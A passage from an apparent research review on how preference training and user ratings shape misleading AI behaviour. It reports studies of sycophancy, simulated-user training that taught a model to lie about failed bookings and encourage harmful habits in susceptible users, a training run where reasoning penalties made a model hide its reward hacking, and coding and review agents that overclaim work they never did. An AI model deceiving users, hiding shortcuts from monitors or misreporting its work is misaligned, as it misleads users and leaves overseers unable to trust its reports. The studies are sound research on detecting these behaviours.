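The researchers then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before choosing. With the Arena-based reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they stopped giving both models the full passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original pattern also depended on the older model or on how they prompted it.

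Chandna and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model more accurate when the facts are available. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so their result does not show whether people would have accepted more of the model's remaining errors. They also tested only one of the three setups.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of hurried evaluators, but a company would have no reason to hide the passage from the model that has to answer. Their paper also described the training as standard and didn't mention the cuts. The fairest reading of the study is that approval training rewards persuasion when neither the model nor the grader has the facts, but the study is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

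The programming result is less affected. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. However, the reward was computed by running the programs, so it partly reflected whether they worked. The result still rests on only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rates is barely significant (p = 0.049), and there appears to be no published replication.

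### Training on simulated thumbs-up

The critics don't dispute that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead, but they distinguish feedback from a product's own users from the annotator ratings that Wen and colleagues set out to imitate. One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had co-led a study by Williams and colleagues that trained a model on the approval of simulated users.

The assistant was a copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Another language model played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings and repeated the cycle several times. The assistant started with ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, but it learned harmful behavior within a few cycles.

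In the booking experiment, the booking tool always returned an error. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted this, so it learned not to admit it. Instead, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In other experiments, the assistant strongly agreed with extreme political views and encouraged people to do harmful things they were considering.

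Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when few users reward bad behavior. In simulated therapy conversations, most users valued sound advice, but some gave better ratings when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit. Each user's description contained clues to which kind they were, such as signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

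The RLHF formula in the previous section helps explain how this is possible. It applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the user has revealed, so training can make a behavior common for one kind of user and leave it rare for everyone else. A company that looked only at average behavior could miss it. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to training or using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

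A simulation like this can show that a training method will lead a model to exploit a weakness in user feedback, even if it behaved well beforehand, but not how many real users have that weakness. Williams and colleagues call their simulated feedback plausible for certain minorities of users and acknowledge that some of the setups are unrealistic.

The booking experiment also stopped before the user could discover that there was no ticket. Real customers would find out, and a company that counted their later complaints would penalize the lie. But a user may never discover that a claim to have double-checked a figure was false.

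### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in a real product. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI, the update had made the model flattering and more likely to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

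The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

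OpenAI then missed the problem before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to favorable A/B tests than to its expert testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good.

The evidence that the A/B tests failed is stronger than the evidence that the thumbs-up data contributed to the flattery. The tests favored a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. But OpenAI never reported testing the effect of the ratings separately from the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

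The case is also evidence about flattery rather than displays of effort. OpenAI did not report that the model had started to describe more checks or claim work it hadn't done. The same metrics could plausibly reward such claims, which users would find harder to spot than flattery.

### Displays other than length

No published study appears to have shown directly that RLHF on real people's preferences increases displays of effort other than length. The booking experiment comes close, since approval training led an assistant to report work as complete when it wasn't, but the users were simulated. The invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment also come close, but the missing passages may explain them.

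*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a wider range of misleading language before and after RLHF. Training increased the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A false claim to have checked something could count as an unverified claim, but so could many statements that have nothing to do with effort.

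Reward models also give higher scores to confident answers, which could encourage bold claims of having checked the work. In *One Bias After Another*, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding similar doubt to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. These results show a bias in the reward models, but they don't show that training on those rewards changes a language model's behavior. They also concern confidence, which is different from apparent effort.

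A direct test would count how often a model claims, before and after RLHF, to have searched, checked or compared sources, and match those claims against a log of what it did. It would also have to compare answers of similar length. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, answers more than doubled in length, so a model that mentioned its checks at the same rate per sentence would still have mentioned more checks per answer.

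## Is the reasoning that models display real work?

Much of the reasoning that models display is real work, especially on hard questions. On easy questions, a model's internal state often determines the answer early, but the model keeps writing as if it were still solving the problem. Researchers call this *performative reasoning*. User ratings are probably not the main cause, since developers train reasoning models largely on whether the final answer is correct.

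### Finding the point where the answer is fixed

Readers can't tell from a reasoning trace when the model settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for that point in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

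- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained probes on traces cut off at random points to predict the answer the model eventually gave.
- *Forced answering* cuts the trace short and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A *monitor* is a second language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads only the text so far. It names the option the first model seems to have chosen or replies that it can't tell yet.

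The best probe of R1 identified the eventual answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. An identical probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which suggests that the first probe detected information already in the model rather than computing the answers itself.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

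Boppana and colleagues summarize this with a performativity rate, the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises over the trace and how fast the other method's does:

| Model and comparison | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
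| GPT-OSS, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the text and the internal state approach the answer at the same pace. A rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of the reasoning text is for show. The contrast between recall and science questions is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate on science questions is more than half its rate on recall questions. The monitor was also instructed to wait for clear signs of a preference, which probably widened the gap on questions where the model neutrally reviewed every option.

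One of R1's traces contains surplus reasoning about what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the first word of reasoning, and that confidence never changed. In another trace, about a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

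Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the recall test on smaller models that had learned from R1's output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The same question can therefore prompt real reasoning in a small model and performative reasoning in a large one.

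### Stopping early

If the extra text does nothing, removing it should not hurt accuracy. The researchers tested this by stopping R1 once the probe's confidence was high enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. They report that this saved up to 80% of tokens on recall questions and 30% on science questions, at similar accuracy.

The savings depend on how much confidence the researchers required before stopping. Stopping at 95% confidence on recall questions saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Stopping at 80% confidence on science questions saved 50% of tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. So even on the hard science questions, the models wrote a lot of text that seldom changed the outcome.

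That text may still be useful. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has still checked it. Keeping 97% of the accuracy means losing about one right answer in 33, which may be acceptable in a quiz but not in a tax return. The probe can show that an answer is unlikely to change, but a user who needs the remaining accuracy has a reason to let the model finish the trace.

### Second thoughts and "aha" moments

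Phrases such as "wait" and "aha" are the part of a reasoning trace that looks most like a display of effort. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that an "aha" can't mark a sudden realization, because the model has no internal state that could change in that way. They say the only difference at the next step is that the text contains one more word.

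The probe results are evidence against this. Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every step where R1 backtracked, announced a realization or reconsidered. In 215 of the 522 traces on recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. R1 made one of these moves in 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

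The paper's abstract states that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal confidence, which suggests more than a twofold difference. But the less confident traces were also longer, and R1's overall rate of 3.8% implies that they contained about 85% of these moments. So most second thoughts, but not all, appeared where the answer was uncertain.

The researchers found no consistent link between individual phrases such as "wait" and individual shifts in a model's internal prediction. On recall questions, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. This did not hold on science questions, and in GPT-OSS the phrases tended to come before the jump. The results also changed with the number of steps examined. A "wait" is reasonable evidence that the question was difficult for the model, but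 poor evidence of when its internal prediction changed.

### Longer traces and harder problems

Users may take a long trace as a sign that a problem was hard and the model worked hard on it. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the link between trace length and difficulty with mazes. They measured each maze's difficulty exactly, by counting the operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it.

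Researchers trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a trace, the written record of an algorithm's steps. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly matched the difficulty of the maze. On mazes built by a different method, trace length no longer matched difficulty. The researchers also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls, where it only had to walk from start to finish. It solved 5 of them, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

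Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depended on how closely a problem resembled the training data, not on how much computation it needed. An empty grid is simple, but the model had never seen one. This is good evidence that a long trace can come from unfamiliarity or failure instead of careful work. It is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models, which are far larger and learn from rewards as well as from examples. The maze model also failed on most of the empty grids, so its long traces differ from the extra reasoning R1 produced on questions it could answer easily.

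R1's accuracy only sometimes rises with the length of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several problems from a difficult mathematics competition, R1's accuracy rose as its traces got longer, then fell. In multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. Longer reasoning made a difference only for numbers between those sizes.

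### Checking each step

Boppana and colleagues studied how quickly the answer emerges over a whole trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they used a method called the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal layers. They counted the answer as internally fixed once that probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated it yet.

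The internal reading and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal reading had stopped changing while the model kept writing. Multiplying these figures would not show how much reasoning is performative, because one step could count as several mismatches.

The researchers ran two further tests to see whether the steps written after the answer was fixed had any effect. Replacing these steps with other text lowered final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace off at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This second result is less surprising given that a random cut may come before the model has reached an answer.

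Agreement varied widely around the 61.9% average. On MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was 90% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion version. Models from one family are unlikely to differ that much in how honestly they reason, so the measure probably also depends on other factors, such as how a model phrases its answers. It also tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it is of little use for judging traces that end in a mistake.

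Reasoning could still be useful when its timing was poor. Across 35 combinations of models and problem sets, reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where the text and the internal reading agreed least (correlation of −0.42). One set of planning problems accounts for much of that pattern. On those problems, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reached 98.3% accuracy, even though its text and internal reading agreed on only a third of steps.

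*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found more reassuring results with a similar test. The researchers cut traces at each tenth of their length and measured how likely the model was to give its eventual answer from each point. In nearly all the models they tested, that probability kept rising toward the end of the trace, so the models were using their reasoning. But the average can keep rising even if many individual questions were settled early, so the traces may still contain a good deal of surplus text.

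### Why models write more than they need

Kambhampati and colleagues note that developers usually reward or penalize only the final answer, not the reasoning trace. User ratings can still affect the trace indirectly, because most models are also trained on human preferences, which has made chat answers longer.

Readers' tastes don't seem to have shaped R1's reasoning traces much. In experiments by Kambhampati's group, training on R1's long, meandering traces made smaller models more accurate than training on tidier ones did, but people rated R1's traces lowest for clarity and usefulness. If ratings had driven the style, the traces would presumably be easier to read. The developers' tastes had some influence, though. DeepSeek retrained an earlier version partly because its traces mixed English and Chinese, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the retraining made the model less accurate.

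One alternative explanation lies in the training rule. R1's developers used an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model write a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. If R is the reward for a response, its *advantage* is

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also divides the advantage by the response's length to get the weight of each token. If half the responses in a group are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, a wrong response has an advantage of −1. Each token then has a weight of −0.01 in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one.

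Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation. With the corrected rule, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer, and the model performed about as well. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes to the same bias the growth in response length that others had interpreted as learning to reason. In its experiments with a related method, models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer responses than models trained only on right ones.

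The size of the effect is in dispute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little influence, and that a related algorithm called GSPO pushes toward shorter responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO wrote longer wrong responses than right ones. That is consistent with the bias, but hard questions could also cause both longer responses and more mistakes.

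The bias also does not explain excess reasoning on easy questions well. A strong model answers most of these correctly, and among correct responses, dividing by length instead favors shorter ones. The bias could cause the excess only if a habit learned on difficult training problems carries over to easy ones.

Boppana and colleagues favor the simpler explanation that models aren't penalized for extra words. A reward for correct answers encourages relevant, mostly accurate reasoning, but it doesn't account for length. Suppose 500 more tokens of checking correct one answer in 200. The expected reward rises by 0.005 points with no penalty to offset it, so training favors the checking, even though 199 users in 200 wait for no benefit. A penalty of more than 0.00001 points per token would reverse that. But the lack of a penalty doesn't explain why a model writes extra text that corrects no answers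 at all.

Language models could be imitating people when they display reasoning. People who write out solutions go through the options, express doubts and double-check, and models learn from a great deal of such writing. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek built R1, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any training in reasoning. These phrases became more common after reinforcement learning, but responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

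Other maze experiments by Kambhampati's group suggest that a trace can help even if its content is irrelevant. Models trained on traces from different mazes solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the correct traces. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and mismatched traces. Perhaps the models benefited from a consistent format. The maze results don't show that the content of R1's reasoning is irrelevant, since R1's written reasoning and internal predictions changed together on hard science questions.

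Li and colleagues also compared ordinary models with reasoning-trained ones. At 32 billion parameters, text written after the answer was fixed made up 57.6% of mismatches in the ordinary Qwen2.5 and 37.4% in the version distilled from R1. At 7 billion parameters, the shares were 53.0% in the ordinary model and 57.9% in the distilled version. Performative reasoning therefore doesn't require special training in reasoning. But the ordinary models are chat assistants, so the comparison can't separate the effects of imitating human text from those of preference training.

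Each explanation makes different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one part of the training at a time:

| Possible cause | Where surplus reasoning should appear | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule that divides by length | Mainly in wrong responses, increasing during training | Train the same model with and without the division |
| No charge for extra tokens | Wherever additional checks occasionally help | Add a small charge and see whether length falls faster than accuracy |
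| Imitation of human text | Already present in the base model | Probe the base model, then vary the worked solutions it learns from |
| Human ratings | Mainly after preference training | Add or remove that stage while keeping the rest the same |

No published study appears to have run all four tests on one model. The tests would also need to measure when the answer becomes fixed, because shortening a trace may remove useful checking as well as surplus text. The causes could easily work together, with a model learning the habits by imitation and keeping them because extra tokens carry no penalty.

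### What happens when training grades the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a small run that was not part of any production model, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

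The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it probably exaggerates the fall in shortcuts the model mentioned. If shortcuts became 26% more common overall, the ones it mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the ones it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behavior got worse. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

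The penalty came from an automated part of training, not from users, and this was a single small run. But training on thumbs-up ratings of visible reasoning would also reward or penalize what the model writes there. If users gave lower ratings to reasoning that mentioned a guess or a skipped check, a model trained on those ratings could learn to leave out the mention and still guess or skip the check.

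## Do agents claim work they did not do, and do users notice?

Agents often claim work they did not do, particularly on long and tedious tasks. Users tend to notice when they can see the result, but when an agent claims to have read or checked something, they usually have no result to look at.

*Overclaiming* means reporting work that the agent's record shows it did not do. An agent that opens half the files and says it read them all has overclaimed, even if its findings are correct. An agent that reads every file but misses a bug has not overclaimed. Researchers can test for overclaiming without guessing the agent's intentions, because the software that runs the agent logs every command and its output.

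### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a test called OverclaimBench to give twelve models five review tasks, including checking the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The folders held between 100 and 519 files to review, and each commercial model could take in a folder's text at once. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

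The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review and did not encourage them to hide anything. The eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, as they would for a paying customer.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search that turned up one such line was enough, but a file's name was not. Reading by subagents, the helpers that some agents start to share the work, counted too. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review's report with the list of untouched files and put it in one of three categories:

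- *Admission*: the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything. Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a large group of unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".
- *Omission*: the agent left the gap unmentioned without claiming to have read everything. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but not that it had never opened 85 of them.
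- *Explicit overclaim*: the agent falsely claimed a complete review. Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening one.

Before the runs, the researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | 13.3% | 76.8% |
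| Omission | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, a label Smyth and colleagues apply to both omissions and explicit overclaims. Agents that had seen under 10% of the text were about as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it.

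Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The paper's discussion describes this as a comparison of the chance of missing at least one defect, but it compares the shares of all defects missed. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so an honest report was no sign of a better review. This is partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the errors were hard to spot. Admitting a gap still helps users, because they have no reason to ask for another look at skipped proofs if they believe the agent read all 240.

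Models also misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, by far the lowest rate, but it did not mention the gap in another 66%. When both are counted, Claude Opus 5 misled least often, in 59% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna most often, in 96%. A developer who counted only explicit overclaims would have picked Grok as the most honest model.

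Smyth and colleagues then tested whether sharing the work with subagents would help. In 1,200 further runs, they required or prohibited subagents for six Claude and GPT models. With subagents, the agents reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

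The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Their figures imply that the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because the agents had fewer gaps to disclose. Users were less likely to be misled overall when the agent had subagents, but also less likely to be told about any gap that remained.

### What the review test can and cannot measure

The 67.9% figure applies to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

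Leaving files unread is not always poor work either. An experienced engineer writing one page on a system's biggest security risks might reasonably search for dangerous patterns and never open most of the files, though that would not justify saying "I read everything".

Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. It sorted each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be too strict about what counts as disclosure, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. The omissions are more debatable than the explicit overclaims. When Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21, the judge had to decide how a reader would understand the word. The explicit overclaims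 are easier to settle, and they alone make up more than a third of all runs.

The test probably understates the problem in one respect, because it counted a file as touched if the agent had read even one line. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the text. In one run that touched every file, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and the run still counted as complete.

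A log of what an agent read also doesn't prove that the agent checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some of its reports, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. They suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page. To a user, such a report looks the same as one based on a real check.

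### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that agents gave developers during ordinary work. In a random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support, and 13% contained three or more. One researcher labeled the reports and another verified the labels.

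Yang and colleagues call such claims *unfaithful*, a term that covers more than overclaiming. If an agent edits a file and wrongly says the edit fixed the bug, the claim is unfaithful even though the agent did the editing. To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers analyzed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. A few claims fell into more than one category.

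| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some controls on the page still lacked the change |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", when the saved output showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio presented as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a test of an older version |

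In one case, an agent did real work but wrongly claimed the task was finished. It had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then found that it had pushed its work to the main repository, while the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy. It pushed the work to the right place and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

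Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. This suggests that most false assurances in coding come from overconfidence about real work. But the analysis could include only claims that users had caught. Developers soon find out when a fix doesn't work, but they rarely have a reason to check whether the agent read a file. Smyth and colleagues looked for false claims about reading in every run, which may be why they found so many.

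Users can also expect too much when an agent's report is accurate. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built or improved other agents in 25 tasks, and the researchers tested the results on cases the builders had not seen. The paper lists unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures. It also reports that when builders started from scratch and scored at least 90 out of 100 on their practice cases, the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. A builder could therefore report its practice score truthfully and still deliver an agent that hardly works.

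### Do ratings catch false reports?

Developers are unhappy when they catch a false report. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of users' messages about disputed claims, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first raised the problem, the figure was still 31%. A typical dispute took three more turns from the user. But each dispute began with a user noticing something wrong, so we can't tell from them how often users notice.

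*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, though with simulated users. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 characters of different ages, incomes and skills, who asked nine agents to do tasks on the web. Each simulated user rated the result from 1 to 5 and said whether it thought the agent had done the task. For tasks that should change a website, such as sending an offer or booking a trip, the user rated the result on delivery and again after seeing what had changed on the site.

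The researchers looked at 343 runs of such tasks that scored worse than the same agent had with the original, fully specified instruction. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review the work. That left 205 other failures:

| Agent's final report | Runs | Rating on delivery | Believed done on delivery | Rating after seeing the site | Believed done after seeing the site |
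|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not match the outcome | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Accurate | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

Failed tasks got slightly better ratings when the agent's report was inaccurate than when it was accurate. In one such report, the agent said it had arranged the checkout for a travel booking, although the passenger details form had not gone through. A company that trained on the ratings given at delivery would have rewarded the inaccurate reports over the accurate ones.

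It is less clear that the inaccuracy caused the higher ratings. Seeing the site lowered both groups' ratings by more than 0.8 points but barely changed the gap between them, from 0.34 to 0.32. If the false reports had raised ratings only by hiding the failure, the gap should have shrunk then. Perhaps the agents that misreported had got closer to finishing, or the simulated users still gave some weight to the confident message. The second rating also covered only some of the tasks, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable.

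The groups are also small. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, but by a rough calculation, the 14-point difference in belief that the task was done has a margin of about 14 points. The real margin is probably wider because many of the runs shared the same tasks.

The benefit of seeing the outcome is better supported. Across all 800 failed runs of tasks that should change a website, the simulated users believed the task was done 56% of the time on delivery and 27% after seeing the site. Some of those runs ended because the user had asked the agent to stop. When one successful run and one failed run were paired at random, the rating on delivery was higher for the successful run about 62% of the time, counting ties as half (guessing would give 50%). After users saw the site, this rose to 76%.

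Simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones. Two people rated 990 of the results. On delivery, each person's score matched the simulated user's only about 37% of the time but was within one point nearly 80% of the time. GPT-5.6-terra also judged which reports were inaccurate, and the two raters did not check those judgments.

By that judgment, models differed widely. On information tasks where the agent lost points, 12% of GPT-6 Astra's reports did not match the outcome, compared with 60% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. On tasks that should change a website, the mismatch rate ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

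### Ratings when users can see the progress

User ratings look more reliable in a study of voice assistants. For *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked to one of seven assistants for up to ten minutes and rated it from 1 to 6. The assistants' average satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.85 with their scores on a benchmark of 40 speech and conversation tasks. Overall satisfaction was also more closely related to how well people thought the assistant had helped them reach their goals (0.78) than to how natural it sounded (0.63).

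These users could check the assistant's work unusually easily. In two-fifths of the conversations, which involved tasks such as shopping or booking a flight, an on-screen panel tracked whether the assistant had completed the required steps. Users earned an extra dollar if they completed the task, which gave them a reason to watch. Of the 621 participants who expressed some dissatisfaction, 24% mentioned that the assistant had failed to carry out a task, and 7% complained about missing confirmations or information on progress.

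The correlation is also imprecise, because it compares only seven assistants. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.98.

Even a high correlation across assistants would not show that users catch individual false reports. Suppose one assistant completes 80% of its tasks and another 40%, and both always report success. If users notice half of the failures, they will be satisfied with the first assistant 90% of the time and the second 70%. Their ratings would rank the two correctly, even though users missed half of the false reports. A company could still use those ratings to choose the better assistant, but training on them would reward the false reports that users missed.

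### Where the false reports come from

Automated graders are the best-supported cause of overclaiming, though much of the evidence is a developer's account of one model. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's risks and tests, covers false claims that the earlier o3 model made about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company can see how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves some weight.

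Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Smyth and colleagues cite as the inspiration for their framing, makes a broader argument. He describes agents that oversell incomplete work because they pursue "apparent success" instead of real success or honesty. This explanation fits the OverclaimBench results, but others would too.

Yang and colleagues cite a clearer example of training against an automated judge. The developers of Qwen-AgentWorld trained a model to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

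Graders can catch some of this. Yang and colleagues also mention tests in which a fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by an older GPT-4 model. A report that mixes real work with one false claim is harder to catch. In their own experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra a set of agents' reports and the records of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them, and 87% when given detailed instructions based on the types of claim the researchers had identified.

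Whether a 60% catch rate is enough depends on how the grader treats honest reports of incomplete work. Suppose it gives 1 point to a report of a complete review, 0 if it catches the claim as false, and h points to a report that admits a gap. If it catches a share d of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − d points on average, so overclaiming pays whenever

d < 1 − h

If an admission earns 0.3 points, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims for honesty to score higher. If an admission earns 0.5 points, catching 60% is enough.

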